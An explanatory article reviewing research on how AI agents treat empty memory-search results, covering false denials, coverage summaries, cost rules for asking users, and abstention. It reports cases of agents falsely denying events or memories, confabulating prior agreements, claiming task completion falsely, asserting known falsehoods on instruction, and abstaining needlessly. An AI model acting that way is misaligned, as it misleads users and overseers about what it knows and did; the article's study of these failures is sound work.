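A memory search usually gives the model the difficult kind of evidence, because top-k retrieval returns five or ten records, often with no count of the others or explanation of how the search chose these. Min and colleagues use the top 20 results of a keyword search as an example of evidence that can't support a "no". In *DeclineCraft*, Qwen3 read about four kinds of horse armor and mistakenly denied that a fifth existed. A search tool could show how limited its results are by adding a line such as "5 of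 624 records, chosen by similarity". The benchmark suggests that this would help, though it doesn't test memory tools.

It also doesn't include a frontier model. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B are small open models, and Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Larger models might well treat a highlights digest as incomplete.

### Judging a store before searching it

People can often tell whether they know something before they recall it. Someone who can't think of an actor's name may be sure they would recognize it, but know immediately that they have no idea where the actor first went to school. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, ask what a memory store would have to show an agent for the agent to make a similar judgment before retrieving anything.

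The model receives a summary of the store without its contents. It gives the number of records that are active, superseded (replaced by a newer value), retracted (withdrawn, like a cancelled plan) and expired. In one store these numbers are 377, 197, 1 and 49. It also lists the names of the stored attributes, such as *hiking_preference*, by category but without their values. A separate list names the attributes that have superseded values. The standard summary gives only counts for retracted and expired records.

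The model then makes two judgments. The coverage judgment, which corresponds to the feeling of knowing, is whether the store holds anything relevant to the question. The obligation judgment, which most of the paper concerns, is whether the store holds a record that would make the answer wrong if the agent used it, such as the plan for a hike that the user later called off. Neither is about completeness, since a store can hold one relevant record and lack ten others.

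For the main test, Mullick and Tüzün asked each of 148 questions about three versions of the same store. One question is "What should I expect during my next Brazil Carnival trip?" In the first version, the trip is going ahead. In the second, the user has cancelled it, so the count of retracted records is one instead of zero. The third has no record of the trip, and the name *trip_plan* is missing from the list.

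Because the question stays the same, the model can't tell from its wording which version it is looking at. That was a problem in the other question sets, where a simple text classifier could predict many of the labels from the wording, without seeing the store.

The score is the chance that a version with the property gets a higher rating than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. As a baseline, Mullick and Tüzün use a name lookup, which makes the judgment without a language model. Its rating is the highest cosine similarity between the embedding of the question and that of any name on the list of superseded attributes.

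### Records the agent should no longer use

These are the scores for the obligation judgment. The last column is for a longer summary that also names the attributes with retracted and expired records.

| Reader of the summary | Standard summary | All outdated attributes named |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.84 | not tested |
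| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The three stronger models beat the lookup overall because they did better on the 60 questions about retracted and expired records, for which the summary gave only counts. On the 88 questions about superseded values, where the relevant name was on the list, they scored 0.93 or 0.94 and the lookup scored 0.92, which isn't a reliable difference.

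Mullick and Tüzün confirmed this by moving the extra count from the version with the outdated record to another version. On those 60 questions, the stronger models' scores fell by about 0.3, while the two smaller models showed no reliable change. Relying on the count worked in this test but could easily mislead an agent elsewhere. A count of one retracted travel plan is the same whether the user cancelled the Carnival trip or a weekend in Leeds. Naming the attribute gives the agent a better clue, and every model that received the longer summary improved.

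The tie between the lookup and the stronger models also depends on the lists being short. The lists of superseded names averaged 2.6 entries. When the researchers padded them to 60, the lookup's score on superseded values fell from 0.92 to 0.74, and Opus 5's score fell with it, while Luna and Sol lost only 0.06 to 0.07. Some language models may therefore be worth their cost in a large store, though in a further test that held list length fixed, only Sol kept a reliable lead on both of the paper's measures.

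All these summaries used hand-written records of what had changed in each invented user's life, but a working agent has to rely on what its memory system recorded. Mullick and Tüzün tested this on a larger set of 661 questions, using FR-Bank, a store from their earlier work. When they built the summary from FR-Bank's metadata instead of the correct records, scores fell from 0.73 to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 mini, from 0.82 to 0.71 for Haiku and from 0.75 to 0.59 for the lookup.

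FR-Bank had marked 5,968 of its 18,936 entries as outdated, when only about 102 should have been. Yet after 72% of the changes that replaced an old fact, at least one entry stating the old fact was still marked active. These errors made the summary a poor guide to which records the agent should avoid.

Mem0 overwrites a record when it updates it, so a search can show at most when the record was updated, not what it used to contain. The researchers didn't check Mem0's separate history function, which might have recovered some of the old content.

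Mullick and Tüzün also tested retrieval, and found that an ordinary five-record search returned 54 of the 104 relevant outdated records. Adding a step that fetched outdated records whose attribute names matched the question raised this to 85. Name matching worked as well as a language model for deciding when to use that step. Keeping only the newest record for each attribute, to avoid old plans, found none of the 26 retracted ones. The tests didn't establish whether retrieving more of these records leads to better answers, and they all use the same 40 invented users.

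### Whether the store holds anything relevant

The results for the coverage judgment, in the paper's appendices, are weaker. The researchers used the same 148 questions and three versions to measure how well a model could tell the two versions that had a relevant record from the one that didn't. With the standard summary, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.64, Haiku 0.62 and Opus 5 0.69. Naming the retracted and expired attributes changed these scores by no more than 0.02.

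Opus 5 was the best of the three at separating the versions, but it greatly overestimated what the store held. It gave an average probability of 0.66 that the store covered the question when the relevant record was missing, compared with 0.77 when the record was present and current. An agent that relied on these estimates would often expect to find something that wasn't there.

The names may be part of the difficulty. The store without the Carnival trip still has 54 other records in the same category, and a name like *trip_plan* could refer to any trip. A lookup over the full list of names scored 0.71 when comparing the version with the outdated record to the version with no record. Removing a name can only lower the lookup's highest similarity or leave it unchanged, so this score means that the highest similarity was the same in both versions for 87 of the 148 questions, because some other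 name was at least as close to the question.

Scores were higher on a separate set of 307 questions, where the summary raised Opus 5 from 0.68 to 0.81 and GPT-4.1 mini from 0.50 to 0.70. But in that set, every question the store covered was also about an outdated record, so the two judgments had the same right answers. The wording of the questions also revealed many of the answers. The lower scores from the three-version test are therefore more trustworthy.

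Mullick and Tüzün also tested summaries for two existing memory systems, Mem0 and A-MEM. When they built the summaries from the fields these systems expose, GPT-4.1 mini judged coverage about as well as it did from the question alone. With correct attribute names, it scored 0.88 for Mem0 and 0.90 for A-MEM. These questions weren't controlled like the 148, so the scores probably overstate the model's ability, but the gain suggests that a list of what the store contains is worth keeping.

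Such a list can still only describe what the write step saved. It may raise retrieval recall by helping an agent find a record it would otherwise have missed, but it can't raise write recall. With Mem0's figure from HaluMem, the probability in the dentist example therefore stays at 0.36 or higher.

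## What an agent should do after a search finds nothing

*"Not found" is not "does not exist"* (2026) describes an agent asked to verify an event. The agent searched a chat workspace, found no record of the event and told the person that it had never happened, although it had. One search had put a display name, with spaces, in a field that expected an ID, and the software accepted the malformed filter and returned an empty list instead of an error. Another search returned so much text that the output went to a file, which the agent never opened. The agent had also run a control search to check that the tool worked, but that search left out the malformed filter and so couldn't reveal the fault.

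*A grep told me where to look* (2026) reports a different mistake, in which a system denied having a memory that was in its prompt. The paper's author runs a language-model system whose software searches a memory store before every call. On 22 August the author told the system about completing a course on AI safety. The system replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of earlier conversations. But the prompt for that call contained the author's message from 16 August about finishing the course, labelled as part of a past conversation. Twenty hours later the same system brought up its retrieved memories without being asked, so it could evidently read them.

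The author then searched the logs for phrases that deny having memories. Of 88 calls with memories in the prompt, one contained such a denial, though the search may have missed denials worded differently. The author offers four explanations but can't tell which is right. The model may have overlooked text at the end of a long prompt, failed to treat injected records as its own memory, or repeated a stock phrase that models often produce. It may also have had a reason to hide what it knew, but the author considers this the least supported explanation.

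Each report is one person's account of one case, so neither shows how often such mistakes happen. The two cases call for different precautions. The agent in the workspace needed to check its search, but another search wouldn't have helped the second system, because it already had the right record in its prompt.

### A contract for missing evidence

The labels Song proposes for evidence (resolved, empty match, lookup error and stale) are part of a larger method built around a behavior contract, a written specification of what an agent must do, what it must not do and when it must abstain. The contract lists the evidence the agent needs for each decision. If any item is unresolved, the agent may only abstain or escalate (pass the decision to a responsible person). In both cases, it must name the missing item and may not fill the gap with a default such as zero or false.

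An agent should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. If a user has appointments with two dentists and asks the agent to move "my appointment", the agent should ask which one. If the agent finds no record of any appointment, the request may still be clear, and the agent should say what it couldn't find.

Whether an empty match counts as a verified negative depends on the source's coverage, so the contract has to settle this for each source.

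Song tested the rule on a small program that divides a power demand between two data centres, with no language model involved. In one case the demand was 600 kW. The second centre had 400 kW to spare, and the first had no record. Ordinary code treated the missing record as 0 kW and reported a shortage of 200 kW. The version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the centre with no record. When the first centre's recorded value was 0 kW, both versions correctly reported the shortage.

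There were only three cases, and they show that a programmer can write the rule into software, but not that a language model would follow it. The program also never had to make the hardest decision, whether an empty result from a complete source meant "no", because the true zero was a value in a record. Song's other case study, about approving product reviews, uses invented numbers to illustrate the method.

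The labels alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake in the chat workspace. The software ran the malformed filter without reporting an error, so a tool that relied on the software to report errors would have labelled the result an empty match.

A tool can return more than a label, however. tianpan.co's *No Results Is Not Absence* proposes five details to send back with every result:

- which records the tool searched, and from what period
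- the query it actually ran, after any automatic rewriting
- how far the index lags behind the source
- whether access rules hid any records
- whether it examined every candidate or stopped after the top few

For the dentist question, the tool might return "0 matches for 'dentist' in all 624 messages since 1 March; index up to date; no records hidden". An agent that made the workspace mistake would see the display name in the returned query and might notice the error. The proposal is a practitioner's opinion that has not been tested experimentally, but it fits the results from Min and colleagues. Their models judged coverage almost perfectly when the evidence stated it and the models reasoned step by step.

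tianpan.co also argues that no prompt about being careful with negatives will hold up, so the fix has to be in the tool. That goes too far, since written rules alone cut Claude Haiku 4.5's over-closure by two thirds in the same experiments. A developer can use both. The article also suggests a small piece of software that checks the scope and age of an empty result before the agent may present it as a "no".

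### What to try, and in what order

The following order puts the checks that need the least work first. It is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and no one has tested it as a whole.

1. Check that the search ran as intended. Read any error message, look at the filters, and open any output that the software cut short or wrote to a file.
2. Reword or widen the search. Try "checkup" or "toothache" as well as "dentist", remove a date limit, or read the next page of results.
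3. Try another source, such as the raw transcripts, the user's calendar or a project's files.
4. Ask the user, if the user is likely to know and the answer would change what the agent does.
5. Proceed and state the gap, if the agent can easily undo the work.
6. Stop, if a wrong assumption could do lasting harm, and say what evidence is missing and who might have it.

*"Not found" is not "does not exist"* recommends starting with a positive control, which is a search for something known to be in the store, using the same filters as the failed search. In the article's accompanying workbook, which has four short records, searching for "alpha" in one channel on 3 January correctly returns nothing because the only record from that day contains "beta". Searching for "beta" with the same channel and date returns that record, which shows that the filters work.

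In the chat workspace, the agent could have searched for a message it knew the person had sent, using the same display name in the same field. If that search had also found nothing, it would have exposed the broken filter. If a test search like this succeeds, it still doesn't show that the agent chose the right words for its original query, or that the store contains everything the user said.

Rewording the query also has a risk, because each new search adds more weak matches to the context. When Thakur and colleagues let models search again, the models correctly abstained less often. The agent should therefore accept a new record only if the record answers the question, even when there is nothing else to try.

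The third step matters most when the write step left the fact out of memory. Raw transcripts may still contain the user's remark about the dentist even if the model that extracted facts saved only the detail about the train tickets. If the agent has no access to such a source, it should say so rather than imply that it has looked everywhere.

If its searches find nothing, the agent has to choose whether to ask the user, proceed without the information, or stop. It may make sense to ask the user which dentist they prefer, but it is useless to repeat "When did I last see the dentist?" back to a user who has just asked it. The agent could instead ask for a clue, such as the approximate month or whether the user booked by email.

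### Three situations and six replies

The replies below are for an agent that has completed the first three steps and still has no answer.

| Request | Poor reply | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Did I see the dentist in April?" | "No, you didn't see the dentist in April." | "I can't find a dentist visit in our chats or your calendar for April. Your email might have a confirmation. Shall I look there?" |
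| "Set the retry limit to the number we agreed on." | "Done. I've set it to 5, as we agreed." | "I couldn't find the number we agreed on, so I've used 3 for now. You can change it on the first line of the settings file." |
| "Delete the March backup if nobody needs it." | "Nobody needs the March backup, so I've deleted it." | "I haven't deleted it. I found no request to keep it, but I can't see the finance team's channel. Could someone there confirm?" |

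The first poor reply is an example of over-closure. In the second, the agent confabulates an agreement. The number might work well, but the user now believes it came from an earlier discussion and has no reason to check it. The good reply lets the work continue because the user can change one line later.

In the third task, the agent should stop because it can't restore a deleted backup. The workspace report describes a similar near miss. An inventory note listed two files for deletion as old copies of published articles. This was believable because the files had publication dates and web addresses, but they were also marked as drafts. A later check found neither in a listing of 454 published posts. The files held about 16,000 words of unpublished material, and the author kept them.

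That inventory note included a warning that nobody had rechecked an earlier conclusion. The warning didn't require anyone to look again before acting, so it gave little protection. An agent's caveat also gives little protection if the agent deletes the backup anyway.

An interface can also change the wording of a reply before the user sees it. Song gives the example of a system that returns "insufficient evidence" while the screen shows a green card reading "Confirmed". Anyone testing an agent's replies therefore needs to check what the user sees.

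Users may also press for an answer. In one of Song's test scenarios, a customer asks whether a review meets the guidelines while the policy service is down, then demands a best guess. The agent should disclose the outage and send the review to a person, since a guess could get the review published. For the dentist question, a guess would be harmless if the agent called it one. "I have no record, but you usually go in spring" isn't confabulation if records show a pattern of spring visits.

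### When a question costs less than a denial

Suppose the agent is filling in a form for a new dental practice, which asks whether the user has seen a dentist in the past six months. A search finds nothing. In the earlier example with Mem0's write recall, an empty result lowered the probability of a mention from 0.50 to 0.40. Take 0.40 here as the chance that there was a visit. If D is the cost of wrongly writing "no" and Q is the cost of asking the user, then

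expected cost of writing "no" = 0.40 × D

cost of asking = Q

Asking is better when D is more than Q / 0.40, or 2.5 times Q. If the user takes ten seconds to answer, asking is worthwhile when a false "no" would cause more than 25 seconds' worth of trouble. This assumes that the user knows the answer and that a correct "no" causes no trouble.

When a search finds nothing, whether the agent should ask the user depends on how likely it is that the missing item exists anyway. If that probability is 0.08, asking is worthwhile when a false denial would be more than 12.5 times as bad as asking. At 0.01, it would have to be more than 100 times as bad. In a conversation, the agent can also say "I have no record of one", which is true even if the item exists. However, that reply doesn't give the agent an answer to enter on a form.

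Another search might reduce the doubt before the agent asks. Suppose rewording raises retrieval recall from 0.8 to 0.9. Write recall stays at 0.429, so the chance of finding a record of a visit rises from 0.343 to 0.386, and the probability after an empty result is

0.5 × (1 − 0.386) / (0.5 × (1 − 0.386) + 0.5) = 0.38

The better search barely changes the estimate. Among the 166 users with an empty result in the earlier example, it would find about four more records and still miss about 62 mentions, most of them because Mem0 never saved them.

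Raw transcripts could help much more, because they hold all 100 mentions. If a search of the transcripts finds 80 of them, at most 20 remain among the 120 users for whom the agent has found nothing. The probability that the search missed a mention then falls to 0.17 or lower. At 0.17, asking would still be better if a false denial is ten times as bad as asking a question, but not if it is only four times as bad.

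### Choosing the next check by its expected value

In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of reasoning into a rule for an agent in a text-only household simulation. Their method, GAVA, handles corrections from a user who may be wrong, such as a claim that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. GAVA can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the cabinet or ask the user about it. It treats a claim with no evidence as unknown, not false.

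If π is the probability that the claim is true, the expected costs of deciding at once are

accept: (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim

reject: π × cost of rejecting a true claim

Let r be the lowest expected cost among accepting, rejecting and asking. An inspection costs C and has a probability ρ of settling the matter. If it doesn't settle it, GAVA falls back on the option that costs r. The expected cost of inspecting is therefore C + (1 − ρ)r, and the value of inspecting is

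r − [C + (1 − ρ)r] = ρr − C

GAVA inspects when the value of inspecting is above zero. In the saltshaker example, π is 0.5 and each kind of mistake costs 1, so accepting and rejecting both have an expected cost of 0.5. Asking costs 0.25. Inspecting costs 0.10 and is certain to settle the matter, so its value is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. GAVA opens the cabinet, finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. It doesn't conclude that the saltshaker is missing from the rest of the house, because the simulator's list is complete only for that cabinet.

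The same rule can rank the searches for the dental form. Suppose a false denial is harmful enough that asking the user is the best fallback, and count the burden of one question as 1. A search is then worth running if its burden is less than its chance of finding a record. The reworded search finds a record for about 4 of the 166 users, so it is worth a burden of up to 0.026. The transcript search finds one for at least 46, so it is worth up to 0.28. Both may pass this test if the agent can run either in a second without bothering the user, but the transcript search justifies far more effort. The rule undervalues both searches because it ignores how another empty result lowers the probability that a record exists. An empty reworded search lowers it only from 0.40 to 0.38, but an empty transcript search lowers it to 0.17 or less, which could make the question unnecessary.

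In Cheng and colleagues' main comparisons, the penalty was 1 unit for an action, 6 for a wrong decision, and between 0.75 and 3 for a question. The best version of GAVA used data from training games about where objects usually are. Its total penalty per scenario was lower than that of a method that always inspected when it could, by 0.49 units in one set of 340 scenarios and by 0.58 in another set of 308. It made four factual errors in each set.

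It is less clear whether inspecting adds anything to well-judged questions. A version with the same data that could ask but not inspect averaged 0.21 more units of effort and penalties per scenario (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 0.63). Every method completed every household task, so the savings were in effort and the assigned penalties. The experiments used simulated users and no memory searches. Opening a cabinet shows everything in it, whereas searching a memory store usually returns a few similar records, so an agent searching memory would have to estimate ρ, which GAVA mostly did not have to do.

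### Withholding a weak memory

Sometimes it is best to withhold a weak match from the answering model. *Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) describes a controller that decides when to do this for coding agents. Two software faults can produce similar error messages but need different repairs, so a similarity search could easily retrieve the wrong repair. In one pair from Iscan's own work, the first fault required closing a lingering database connection and the second required updating the database's structure.

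The controller uses 16 features of each search to choose among seven actions. The features include the best score, its lead over the second-best, whether the commands and file paths match, and how often similar memories have misled the agent before. Four of the actions put some form of memory in the prompt. In the other three, the agent continues without memory, explicitly declines to use it, or asks for feedback.

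Iscan sets the rewards so that using a wrong memory hurts more than using a right one helps. An accepted memory earns 1 point, and a verified one earns 2. A wrong memory costs 4, while correctly withholding one earns 0.5. Suppose a retrieved repair has probability p of being right, and a right one is both accepted and verified. Leaving out small costs for time and text, using it has the higher expected reward when

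3p − 4(1 − p) > 0.5(1 − p)

This is true when p is above 0.6, so the controller should withhold a memory that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

Iscan replayed 40 recorded events with each of two random seeds, and the controller never put a wrong memory in the prompt. With its three withholding actions removed, it did so in 14 of the 80 replays (17.5%), the same rate as ordinary retrieval. The two seeds may not count as independent evidence. A version without the learning component also never inserted a wrong memory, so being allowed to withhold a memory seems to explain the result better than the learning does.

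The tests used replay data, with labels that determined whether a memory was wrong, and no live language model. The results therefore don't show whether an agent would have fixed more bugs. In a separate test with 56 cases and a cautious threshold, the controller never used a memory, so it scored the same as a program that always refuses. Using no memory was right in 57.1% of the cases, but a stored repair would have helped in the other 42.9%.

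### Anthropic's instructions and tests

Anthropic lets users on paid plans ask Claude to search their earlier conversations. Simon Willison compared the published system prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and quotes a new instruction closely related to the problem of a search that finds nothing. Before Claude says it lacks access to something, such as a calendar or past conversations, it must call a function named *tool_search* to check whether a suitable tool is available.

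This instruction addresses mistakes like the one in August, when a system denied having memories that it had. It doesn't cover what Claude should do when the right tool runs and returns nothing, which was the problem in the chat workspace. A developer could add a similar rule that lets Claude say "I have no record" only after checking the search, and "it didn't happen" only if the source covers the question.

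Anthropic also tests for a related failure it calls input hallucination. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes this as claiming to have tools that nobody provided or inventing content for missing inputs. The test has two sets of 500 prompts, one for each problem. By Anthropic's figures, Opus 4.7 responded honestly to 89.5% of requests for an unavailable tool and 91.8% of prompts that referred to missing context. Mythos Preview scored 84.8% and 93.8%.

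Failure rates of 6% to 15% are concerning because a prompt that refers to a missing document resembles a question about a missing memory. But in these tests the tool or text is absent from the start, whereas an agent with a memory store has a working tool and usually receives some text that looks relevant. That difference could make an invented answer more or less likely. By February 2026, Anthropic was also examining what models say about results they do receive, with a case study on misrepresented tool results in its Opus 4.6 system card.

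Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. However, when it answers factual questions without access to sources, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A model that handles missing inputs better therefore isn't necessarily more cautious when it doesn't know an answer.

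Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often goes along with system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. This matters for developers who forbid the reply "no record", as the prompt from Mem0's code does in some cases, because a model that follows the developer's instructions closely may follow that one too.

### Too many questions and too many caveats

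An agent that asked about every gap would be tiresome, and people delegate work partly to avoid such questions. The experiments give some support to this objection. Iscan's controller became useless in the 56-case test because it refused everything. When Min and colleagues told Qwen3.5-9B to answer "unknown" when in doubt, it made fewer false denials but abstained needlessly more than twice as often.

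Under the cost rule, asking the user isn't always worthwhile after an empty search. With Mem0's figures, asking all 166 users with an empty result would prevent about 66 false denials, or about one for every 2.5 questions. If the store and search together found 99% of mentions, 101 users would have an empty result, and asking them all would prevent just one false denial. Frequent questions are therefore often a sign of a poor memory store, and a developer can reduce them by improving what the agent saves.

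An agent can also do more of the checking itself. Random Chaos' *Claude Opus 4.7 system prompt*, a summary of Willison's comparison, reports that the newer prompt has Claude use tools such as search or a calendar before asking the user about ambiguous details. Willison also quotes an instruction to keep caveats brief and spend most of the reply on the main answer. The good replies in the table need only about a sentence to acknowledge the gap.

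Song's method treats excessive caution as a measurable error. An "avoidable abstention" is a refusal or escalation when the agent had both the evidence and the authority to act. Song would limit the rate of these abstentions and hold back any release that exceeds the limit, so that an agent can't pass its safety tests by sending every decision to a person. A developer could measure the rate by putting known facts in a test store and counting how often the agent claims to have no record of them.

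An agent often doesn't need to mention that a search found nothing. If a user wants a list of restaurants near the trailhead and the agent finds no record of allergies, it can give the list without asking about them, because the user will choose the restaurant and order the food. But if the user asks it to order lunch for the group, it should ask about allergies before it pays.
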